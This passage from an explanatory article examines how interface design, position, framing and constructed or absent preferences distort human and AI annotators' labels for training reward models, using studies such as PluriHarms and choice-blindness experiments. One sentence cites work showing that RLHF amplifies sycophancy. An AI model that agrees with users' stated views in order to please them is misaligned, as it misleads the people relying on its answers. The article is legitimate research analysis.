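Here $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, $w_i$ is that attribute's weight, and $\theta$ sets how much the comparisons matter. A disadvantage twice as large counts more than twice as much.

Suppose the cheap beer scores 8 for cheapness and 5 for quality, and the better beer scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, their attribute totals are the same. Each has an advantage of 3 and a disadvantage of 3, so each gets 0.5 from the comparison. Now add a decoy with scores of 8 and 4. The cheap beer has an advantage of 1 over the decoy and no disadvantage, so it gains 1, which brings its comparison total to 1.5. The better beer has an advantage of 4 and a disadvantage of 3, so it gains 0.57, which brings its total to 1.07.

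If the decoy is replaced with a luxury beer that scores 2 for cheapness and 11 for quality, the better beer becomes the middle option. It is 3 points ahead of each rival on one attribute and 3 behind on the other, so its total from the two comparisons is 1. The cheap beer is 6 points ahead of the luxury beer on cheapness and 6 behind on quality. If a disadvantage of 6 counts as 12, the cheap beer gains only 0.33 from that comparison, for a total of 0.83. The better beer therefore wins, even though all three beers have the same combined score for cheapness and quality.

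### Similar answers and obvious improvements

Fixed scores can also mispredict choices when there is no attraction effect. Suppose annotators split evenly between poem A and poem B. Adding a copy of A with one word changed would probably divide A's supporters, leaving about 25% for each version and 50% for B. The formula gives all three poems the same score, so it predicts a third for each. The same error can arise when people choose from several answers by one model, because some may be near copies.

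The problem remains when people see only two answers at a time. Suppose D is poem A with a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone prefers A to D, but B may beat D only 55% of the time. Since A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that A will also beat D only 55% of the time. Huber and colleagues made the point more generally. On a single scale, an option that always loses to one rival must be infinitely far below it, but it can be only a finite distance below a rival it sometimes beats.

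*RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that people's preferences for text violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the formula's requirement that a preference between two options not depend on what else is available. It warns that training methods that assume IIA can reward answers that conflict with people's preferences. For text, this concern is better supported than the attraction effect.

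### The attraction effect with realistic options

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect use products described by numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 participants, in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. None of the studies found the effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape drinks. When the researchers added a diluted grape drink, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%. The attraction effect would have raised that share, although the evidence for the fall was borderline.

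The researchers then kept the options almost the same and changed how they presented one attribute. They showed a gamble's chance of winning as either a percentage or a shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph.

| Options and number of people | Target's share without and with a decoy: numbers | Target's share without and with a decoy: pictures |
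|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 | 14%, 28% | 24%, 26% |
| Gambles, 791 | 21%, 37% | 34%, 35% |
| Televisions, 240 | 33%, 57% | 53%, 35% |

A larger television study, with 4,033 people, again found the attraction effect with numbers but not with pictures. It did not repeat the fall from 53% to 35%, so that fall may have been chance. When other participants rated the picture quality before choosing, a small attraction effect appeared, an increase from 34% to 41%. A similar step with gambles produced no effect.

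Frederick and colleagues reproduced an earlier attraction effect using its original materials, which described quality in both numbers and words. When they removed the numbers and left the words, the effect disappeared. This result is the most relevant to chatbots because annotators also read prose and form their own impression of its clarity or tact. A clumsy imitation of poem A is therefore unlikely to help A much, and could even make it less appealing. An attraction effect would be more likely if the interface showed numerical scores for accuracy and style beside each answer. These predictions are inferred from consumer research, and no published study seems to have tested attraction or compromise effects in people choosing among chatbot answers.

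### Seeing answers together or alone

People's preferences can change depending on whether they see options side by side (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). The psychologist Christopher Hsee tested this in a 1996 experiment with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, $27 against $19, but among people who saw only one, offers were higher for the intact dictionary, $24 against $20.

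Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. Similarly, an annotator who reads one answer about a tax rule may notice its tidy layout and miss an omitted exception. A second answer that includes the exception makes the omission visible. Side-by-side comparison exposes an important difference here, but it can also draw attention to a trivial one that a user who sees only one answer would never notice.

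Most of the evidence on AI output comes from studies that change several things at once. Bansal and colleagues' finding that side-by-side ratings often disagreed with separate ones is consistent with Hsee's account, but ordinary disagreement between annotators may explain much of the mismatch. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a closer match between methods. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with annotators' preferences between them. Even so, when two answers had the same rating on the five-point scale, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Like the ties in Bansal and colleagues' study, those cases are not necessarily reversals.

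Separate ratings also depend on the other items in the batch. In *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) placed the same 36 gambles among 195 others, which were mostly poor in one condition and mostly good in the other. About 40 students judged the gambles in each condition. The surrounding gambles changed the size of the ratings and prices students gave but had little effect on how the 36 gambles ranked.

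If annotators behave similarly, ratings within one batch should still put answers in a sensible order, but a 5 from a batch of weak answers may not mean the same as a 5 from a batch of strong ones. A developer who compares ratings across batches and turns them into pairs could create preferences that no annotator held. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's condition also changes during a session and proposes a way to audit for this, but the idea still needs direct measurement.

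### Position on the screen

Position is the clearest case of an irrelevant influence, because the person who uses the AI system will not know which side of an annotator's screen an answer was on. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

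Annotators of AI output show much smaller effects. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found a 5.1% difference in preference favouring the answer that annotators saw later. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Position bias can therefore have affected only a small share of verdicts, particularly since people would change some even if they saw the options again in the same order.

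A small effect matters most when the answers are close in quality. Suppose appearing second adds 0.1 to an answer's score. If the two answers are equally good, the second wins 52.5% of the time. If one answer is 2 points better, it wins about 87% of the time when shown first and 89% when shown second. Showing each answer first half the time mostly turns the bias into extra noise. The bias is more harmful if one model's answers always appear second, because that model then gets the bonus in every comparison.

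AI judges have often shown larger position effects. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites earlier figures of 25% to 75% for versions of GPT-4 and Claude. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), researchers asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model to compare summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. When the largest model did this, it nearly always chose the first summary.

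The direction of position bias varies between judges. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that AI annotators tended to favour the second position. Moving the answer that people preferred from first place to second raised the AI annotators' agreement with people from 63% to 69%. A developer therefore can't correct one judge using the bias measured in another. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, which fits the arithmetic above. But position effects aren't always large, since the AI judge in *PARIKSHA* was also more than 90% consistent.

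### Length and formatting

Unlike position, length and formatting are part of the answer the user receives. Annotators can reasonably prefer an answer for either one, since numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow and a longer explanation may include a necessary warning. But when annotators use length or layout as a shortcut for judging quality, they reward padding or wrong answers with convincing headings.

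Correlations do not separate these cases. Wu trained a reward model on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. Length therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and some of that may reflect useful content. The correlation may not come from the annotators, because it was still 0.15 when Wu randomly swapped half of the labels, which left nothing to learn about people's preferences.

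A better test would hold the content fixed. Annotators could compare an answer with a padded version that adds no information, or the same text with and without headings. Researchers could then check whether people who used the preferred version found what they needed faster or remembered it better. If they did, the preference would be worth training on. If annotators stopped favoring that version once they had time to check the facts, the preference would look more like a shortcut.

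The better response may also depend on where the AI system will run. A table that looks clear in the annotation window is hard to follow when read aloud, and a bulleted list can show up as stray asterisks in a plain-text message. An annotator who sees the table on a screen can reasonably prefer it, but the developer would be wrong to apply that preference to a voice assistant.

### Instructions and beliefs about the system

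There is less evidence that instructions affect human annotators than the disease problem might suggest. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the question shifted people's preferences in some settings, but they studied sequences of actions in simple tasks rather than chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether annotators respond consistently when equivalent items are worded differently, which can be done with the reworded harm prompts in the PluriHarms dataset.

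AI judges also respond to wording. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment in which words such as "more" or "less" in logically equivalent maths problems biased models' answers towards the word used. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) used language models to label business texts and found that choices such as the prompt wording and the model changed results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Not all of that range is a framing effect, because using a different model or category definition changes the measurement itself.

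Annotators' beliefs about the system's abilities can also affect their comparisons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two routes for a self-driving car. A short road along a cliff is better for a skilled driver, but a longer inland road is better for a clumsy one. Someone comparing videos of the two routes may therefore consider how well the car would drive after training, as well as what the videos show.

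In one experiment, one group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving, but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. This is modest evidence from driving videos, and it doesn't establish whether an annotator who expects a chatbot to invent facts would favour more cautious text.

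Annotators' beliefs about the system's abilities may be relevant to how they should label. Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should take the system's limits into account, and in their simulations the trained agent usually did best when the labels reflected an accurate view of its abilities. On their account, the problem is mistaken beliefs about the system.

People may also answer differently when they know their answers will train an AI system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair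 share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing this after learning that their decisions no longer trained it.

These studies are larger than the driving experiment, but they also differ from text annotation, where annotators don't give up money by preferring one poem to another. If the effect carries over, an annotator who finds a sarcastic answer funnier might still choose the polite one, because a system that talks to millions of people should be polite. The label would then record how the annotator thinks the system should behave. A developer might want that judgment, but it doesn't show which answer the annotator enjoyed more.

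## Whether annotators had a preference to report

Rewording a question, changing the scale or adding a rival answer can change an annotator's judgment. The annotator may have had a preference that the question distorted, or may have had none until asked. A developer can reduce distortion with clearer questions and more annotators, but these can't recover a preference the annotator didn't have before being asked.

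### Three views of what a question does

Psychologists found that people would choose one bet but put a higher price on another, and came to doubt that people always had an existing preference for the questions to distort. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.

Slovic takes three views of value from a 1990 article by Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. One is that values, like body temperature, exist whether or not anyone measures them, and people report them with some error. Another is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third is that people commonly make their values while answering. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preference reversals fitted the third view best.

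Suppose again that 73 of 100 clicks favour the rhymed goldfish poem. If preferences are like temperatures, which exist before anyone measures them, 73% is a noisy measurement, and more annotators would make it more precise. If people know their preferences directly, one click from each person is enough, and anyone who later changes their answer has made a mistake. If people construct their preferences when asked, 73% describes the preferences they formed in response to this question and layout. Another layout might produce 60%, and no fact about the annotators would make either figure the correct one.

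Slovic limits the thesis to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies, so it doesn't imply that people lack a settled preference between tea and coffee. Annotation includes both kinds of case. Almost anyone who asks a question in English prefers an English answer to one in a language they can't read, but few people have a ready-made ranking of two competent explanations of a tax rule.

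### How people build an answer

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on an account by the political scientist John Zaller, in which a person holds many considerations about a topic, some of them conflicting, and answers based on the few that come to mind. Suppose 60% of the considerations an annotator could apply to the two poems favour A. An annotator who recalls three at random and goes with the majority picks A 65% of the time. If the instructions mention humour, and this lowers the chance that each recalled consideration favours A to 40%, the rate falls to 35%, although the annotator has not changed any opinion about either poem. Thinking a little longer makes the answers only slightly more consistent, since recalling five considerations instead of three raises the original rate from 65% to 68%.

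Answers that vary with context still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can defend training on it. But the developer has to decide which contexts to count, and that decision affects the percentage because different contexts bring different considerations to mind.

People also need a way to combine the considerations they recall. Slovic lists several strategies, such as ignoring features that the options share, dropping small differences, and looking for extra reasons until one option is better in every respect. Often people choose by the most important attribute. In a 1975 study, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, until the two seemed equal in value. When the same people later had to choose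 from the pairs, they tended to take the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important, rather than picking at random.

The strategy people use can depend on the form of the question. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same descriptions with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. The researchers suggest that choosing encourages a simple rule that is easy to justify, such as putting lives first, while filling in a number makes people trade lives against money. Likewise, an annotator might pick the more accurate of two responses when choosing between them,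 but give style more weight when scoring them.

People may also temporarily change their values to fit the decision they are making. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to rate job features, such as a private office or a 35-minute commute, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs, one with a higher salary and more holiday, and the other with a shorter commute and a private office. They rated the features again just after choosing and a week later.

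An index of how far the ratings favoured the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it, then fell to 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment, 82 students chose from two pairs of jobs, and three of the four groups of choosers had returned to roughly their original ratings within 10 to 15 minutes. Earlier experiments by members of the same team had found that the shift mostly happens before people commit to a choice, so they are not just justifying a decision they have already made.

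These shifts amplified leanings the students already had, and Simon and colleagues found no sign that the shifts reversed any. The return to earlier ratings also counts against an extreme version of the construction thesis, in which answers reflect nothing stable, although samples this small cannot show that the ratings returned exactly. If annotators behave the same way, a click may correctly show which response they prefer, while the strength of preference they report at that moment exaggerates a slight leaning.

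### People who answer without a view

People who construct a preference have relevant considerations to build it from. Others have no view but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the same Americans' answers in interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next.

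Converse used the timing to work out why. If opinions drift steadily, answers should agree less over four years than over two, so a two-year correlation of 0.5 would imply a four-year correlation of about 0.25. But if half the public has fixed opinions and the other half guesses each time, the correlation is about 0.5 over either period. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the answers closely fitted a mixture of fixed opinions and guesses.

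The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can make people with stable attitudes look as if they are guessing. Similarly, an annotator who scores the same answer very differently on two occasions may have no view of it, or may have interpreted an instruction such as "rate the quality" differently each time.

In principle, constructed preferences and non-attitudes respond differently to a change in the question. If annotators are constructing a preference from relevant considerations, mentioning humour should make them more likely to choose the funnier poem. An annotator with no view may ignore the mention of humour and click whichever poem is on the left. A single click cannot distinguish these cases, and people can fall between them.

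### Discovered, inherent and arbitrary preferences

Some economists and psychologists accept the experiments on reversals and context but doubt they show that people construct their preferences. Charles Plott, who had confirmed the bet reversals with Grether, proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences and discover them through experience. In his account, their first answers are impulsive, and practice, incentives and feedback bring later answers closer to what they want. The auctions in which bet reversals faded support this view.

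But an auction could also teach people to construct a consistent set of preferences. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people different kinds of practice. If everyone reached the same ranking regardless of the practice, that would favour the view that they were discovering preferences they already had. If the rankings depended on the kind of practice, the practice would have helped to create them. Annotators mostly give first answers, which are unreliable under either explanation.

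Itamar Simonson, co-author of the model of context effects described earlier, argued in 2008 that people also have inherent preferences, meaning dispositions to like certain things before they encounter them. A person who has never read a limerick may love the first one they see, and their sense of humour explains this better than the wording of a question does. Experiments on preference construction are poorly suited to detecting such dispositions because researchers usually match the options closely so that small influences can tip the choice. Simonson's view is most convincing for annotators when one answer is much better than the other, since the interface then has little effect on which one they choose.

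In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that an irrelevant number influenced how much students would pay for products in general, but the students' prices still followed a sensible order. They asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered roughly two to three and a half times as much as those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

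The size of this effect is in doubt, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects when they re-examined it in 2012. But the possibility matters for annotation, because annotators could answer consistently without having held any value before the question. An annotator's first score might be arbitrary and pull all the later scores up or down. Clicks would be less affected, since they record only which answer the annotator judged better.

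### One answer, several scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in judgments of AI output. They divide annotators' responses into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when someone misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if they have not fully settled it.

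They argue that these distinctions would still matter under a more elaborate statistical model of annotator error, because each kind of response needs different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains information that depends on the question. Consistency checks can also miss that annotators are answering different questions. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as informative and another always reads it as emotionally supportive, both will look reliable.

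One of their two datasets, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 pairs of scores at least 15 points apart that the same person had given to the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. They then judged what had probably gone wrong in each case.

| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
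| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs because the scores differed, so 57% is the share of non-attitudes among inconsistent pairs, not among all ratings. They do not report how many identical answers received similar scores. Three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so a single annotator may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

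The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They typically called a case a non-attitude if the answer was clearly good or bad and they could think of no plausible preference about it. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the strong link between type of content and classification as evidence for their taxonomy, but it follows largely from how they classified the cases.

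Some annotators may have had a reason for changing their score. The researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but the earlier conversation and the other answers on the screen could still have differed. PRISM participants saw replies from several models to their opening message. An annotator who has a view might score a plain greeting 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a warmer one, which would be a context effect.

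The paper's wider estimate of inconsistency in PRISM is hard to interpret. The main results give 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), while an appendix using the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%). The claim that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs fits the larger set better. If that set matches the prompts but not the answers, as its size suggests, many of the apparent conflicts are different scores for different answers.

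### Similar requests, different harm scores

The other dataset contains requests to a chatbot but no answers. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Participants imagined that the chatbot would give a helpful and accurate response.

Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that three of these pairs differed only in wording. In 281 cases, one person had rated both requests in one of these three pairs, and in 16.7% of those cases the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing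 automatic shutdown.

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor requests may not be equivalent. Annotators rated one of them 15 points higher on average, which could be a framing effect or a reasonable reaction to its explicit mention of ignoring alarms. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 11 versions of each starting request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them, so two very similar requests like these were probably written to differ in harm. Without the reactor pair, the share of large differences falls from 16.7% to about 13% (25 of 190 cases).

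Even this lower figure can't be attributed to wording, because nobody knows how much the same people's scores would have differed for an identical request. The median participant took 65 minutes over the session, which also included a long questionnaire, so people spent less than half a minute on a typical request. Li and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check, but someone who passes three checks can still misread a request. The app requests had almost the same average scores, although 22% of individuals scored them more than 30 points apart. If wording caused these differences, it raised some people's scores and lowered others' by similar amounts, but random lapses would produce the same pattern.

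Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with minor changes of wording, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) shifted a score by at least 15 points.

In the four pairs that the researchers considered different in harm, annotators scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. The researchers regard this as a sign of non-attitudes. In one case that is hard to explain otherwise, an annotator gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. But a single researcher decided which request in each pair was worse, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one pair, the request that counted as milder included a stated safety purpose, which an annotator might reasonably have distrusted.

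Other results from the same dataset suggest that most annotators had something to report. Three plainly harmful requests received an average score of 92, and three plainly harmless ones received 7. Li and colleagues also tested how well language models could predict a person's scores for 50 requests from scores for 100 others. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by about 20 points on average when it was given that person's own scores, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average scores. If the scores were pure guesswork, a person's earlier ones would not have helped. But some of the improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to score high or low, which may reveal little about what they value.

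### Consistency and strictness

The claim by Ghafouri and colleagues with the most direct consequences for training is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Its meaning depends on how they measured inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of }a\text{'s scores in theme }t}{\text{expected variance in random groups of }a\text{'s scores}}.$$

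Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as they do across randomly selected requests. Most annotators had average ratios below 1, so their scores had some structure, varying less within themes on average. Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted the ratio, so it is difficult to attribute the inconsistency to any one group.

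But requests within a theme can differ greatly in severity, so a high ratio can come from careful distinctions between them as well as from guessing. Suppose two annotators rate the same five requests about weapons, and the expected variance is 1,000 for both. One gives scores of 85, 90, 95, 95 and 100, which have a variance of 26 and a ratio of 0.03. The other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, rising with the severity of the request, which have a variance of 800 and a ratio of 0.8. By this measure the second annotator is much less consistent, even if that person would give the same scores a week later.

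Annotators with ratios below the median scored requests as more harmful than the others did, by an average of 13 points. The correlation between a person's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. The limits of the scale may explain part of this link, because someone who scores nearly every weapons request above 85 has less room to vary than someone who scores them around 50. Dividing by the expected variance corrects for people who use a narrow range throughout, but not for people who use the whole scale and put every request on a serious theme near the top.

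To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure of 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two results, since 28 requests are just under 18.7%, but a developer would apply only one of these filters.

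The filter also removes half of the annotators. The remaining half gives higher scores, so some borderline requests will cross the threshold whether or not those annotators are more reliable. A useful control would select equally strict annotators without regard to consistency and count how many verdicts changed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether their filtering would improve a reward model.

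Some of the individual contradictions in their study are extreme, which is good reason to check for non-attitudes. But the study cannot show how common non-attitudes are among comparison labels, because both datasets contain scores, not comparisons. A person who scores the same greeting 10 on one occasion and 100 on another might still prefer it to an insult every time.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

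Another test is whether people recognise their own choices. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu adapted the experiment to chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. In four of the 20 comparisons, the page after the participant's choice showed only the answer they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it. Participants then wrote a reason for their choice. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), they did not point out the mistake in their written reason, and 39 of the 50 participants never pointed one out.

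One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second answer for its specific and accurate information.

"Unreported" describes the 91% better than "unnoticed". Language models coded the written reasons and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the answer was not the one they had selected. Complaints that the answer was poor did not count. Some awareness of the swaps was shown by 40% of participants, including nine who described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards but had reported none of their own swaps. Some participants may have assumed the website had made an error and carried on without reporting it.

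Wu also used language models to identify which answer each written reason was about, then checked their classifications by hand.

| Content of the written reason | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 (9.0%) |
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Matched the swapped answer | 42 (21.0%) |
| Too general to match either | 71 (35.5%) |

Participants therefore clearly defended the content of the rejected answer in only 42 cases. In 69 cases, their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. Many people apparently remembered something about what they had liked but either did not recognise that the page showed a different answer or did not say so.

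The experiment shows that people can lose track within moments of which unfamiliar text they chose, and can give plausible reasons for a choice they did not make. Wu found that the reasons people wrote after swaps they didn't report were similar to genuine ones in length and timing. So when a developer asks annotators to explain their clicks, a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the click reflected a preference.

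The swap experiment shows much less about the click itself. Participants clicked before the swap, with both answers in front of them, so the swap could not have affected that judgment. A diner may prefer one of two wines at a tasting and still not notice when the waiter pours the other. The 91% figure also doesn't estimate how many comparison labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation tools record the click without swapping anything. Wu's separate experiments with corrupted labels would need such an estimate.

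Two other findings bear more directly on whether a preference existed. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where random choices would have agreed about 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between people, but many of the preferences may also have been weak, which would make the choices harder to remember. Wu also cites earlier studies in which swaps changed people's later preferences. People who had accepted a swapped face kept the altered preference in later choices, and people changed their voting intentions after researchers secretly reversed their political answers. These changes are stronger evidence that preferences are constructed than a failure to notice a swap is, but Wu did not test for them with chatbot answers.

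The missing test is to show each person the same pair on another day, with both answers visible and no reminder of the earlier choice. If people nearly always chose the same answer again but still failed to report swaps, they would have stable preferences but poor memory of their choices. If their second choices matched their first only about half the time, there would be little reason to think the original clicks reflected a preference. Wu suggests such repeat testing for future research.

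## What a reward model learns from labels shaped by the interface

Training fits a reward model to clicks, regardless of what caused them. The harm this does depends heavily on whether the interface favours the same answer every time.

### An interface term in the formula

Suppose that annotators do have true scores for two answers, and that the interface adds a push. The chance that A wins is then

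$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B+b).$$

The interface term $b$ is positive when the interface pushes the label towards A and negative when it pushes it towards B. It covers anything outside the prompt and the answers that comes from how the developer collected the label, such as the side of the screen on which an answer appears, the wording of the instructions, or the use of clicks instead of ratings. Assuming that answers have true scores favours the standard method, but it gives "wrong order" a definite meaning.

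Suppose the true gap is 0.4, so that A wins 60% of the time without a push. If the interface pushes by 1.0 towards B, A wins only 35% of the time. A developer who doesn't know about the push fits a gap of −0.6, so the reward model ranks B first.

More labels make this worse. With 11 labels, A still gets a majority by luck about 16% of the time, but with 101 labels this falls to about 0.1%.

Checking the reward model on held-out labels from the same interface doesn't help either. Without the push, a model that always ranks A first matches 60% of labels. With it, a model that always ranks B first matches 65%, so accuracy rises even though the push has reversed the order.

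The push can also fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. Suppose clicking adds a bonus $c$ to each answer, perhaps a large one for a tidy layout and none for plain text. Then $b=c_A-c_B$, and the fitted scores are $r+c$. We cannot tell from the clicks whether an answer's score includes a bonus or how large it is.

### Which pushes average out

Now suppose the interface adds 0.5 to whichever answer is on the left. A wins 71% of the time on the left and 47.5% on the right. If each answer appears on the left half the time, A wins 59.3% overall, which gives a fitted gap of about 0.38.

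| Interface effect, with a true gap of 0.4 | A's share of labels | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 for the answer on the left, sides randomised | 59% | 0.38 |
| 2.0 for the answer on the left, sides randomised | 54% | 0.17 |
| 1.0 towards B in every label | 35% | −0.60 |

Equal and opposite pushes shrink the gap because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, but they never reverse it for a single pair. Unequal pushes can reverse it even if they average zero. Suppose A's true lead is 0.2, and the interface pushes by 3 towards A in a quarter of labels and by 1 towards B in the rest. The average push is zero, yet A wins only 47% of the time. The large push doesn't fully offset the more frequent small ones because A's chance of winning cannot exceed 100%.

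Randomising which side each answer appears on removes order effects, apart from some shrinkage, because the effects of the two positions cancel out. It cannot remove the effect of a response mode used throughout. If a project collects only clicks, it has no data that would offset the effect of clicking. The same is true of instructions that every annotator reads.

Even a small bias in the labels matters if it is consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an illustrative case in which stressful conditions affect 20% of labels and raise the chance of choosing one kind of answer by 15 percentage points in those labels. The overall rate rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. With $\beta=0.1$, that multiplies the ideal trained model's odds of writing the favoured answer by 3.3. The same arithmetic applies to any consistent bias.

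Hiring more annotators under the same conditions helps little. The same paper calculates that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimate less precise, and adding annotators does not reduce the average shift in their labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the learned reward picks up another consistent bias, annotators' preference for answers that agree with the user's stated view.

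### Hidden context and the Borda count

An interface can also have different effects in different sessions, and the data may not record which session produced each label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' judgments but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the interface, who the annotator is and which instructions they followed.

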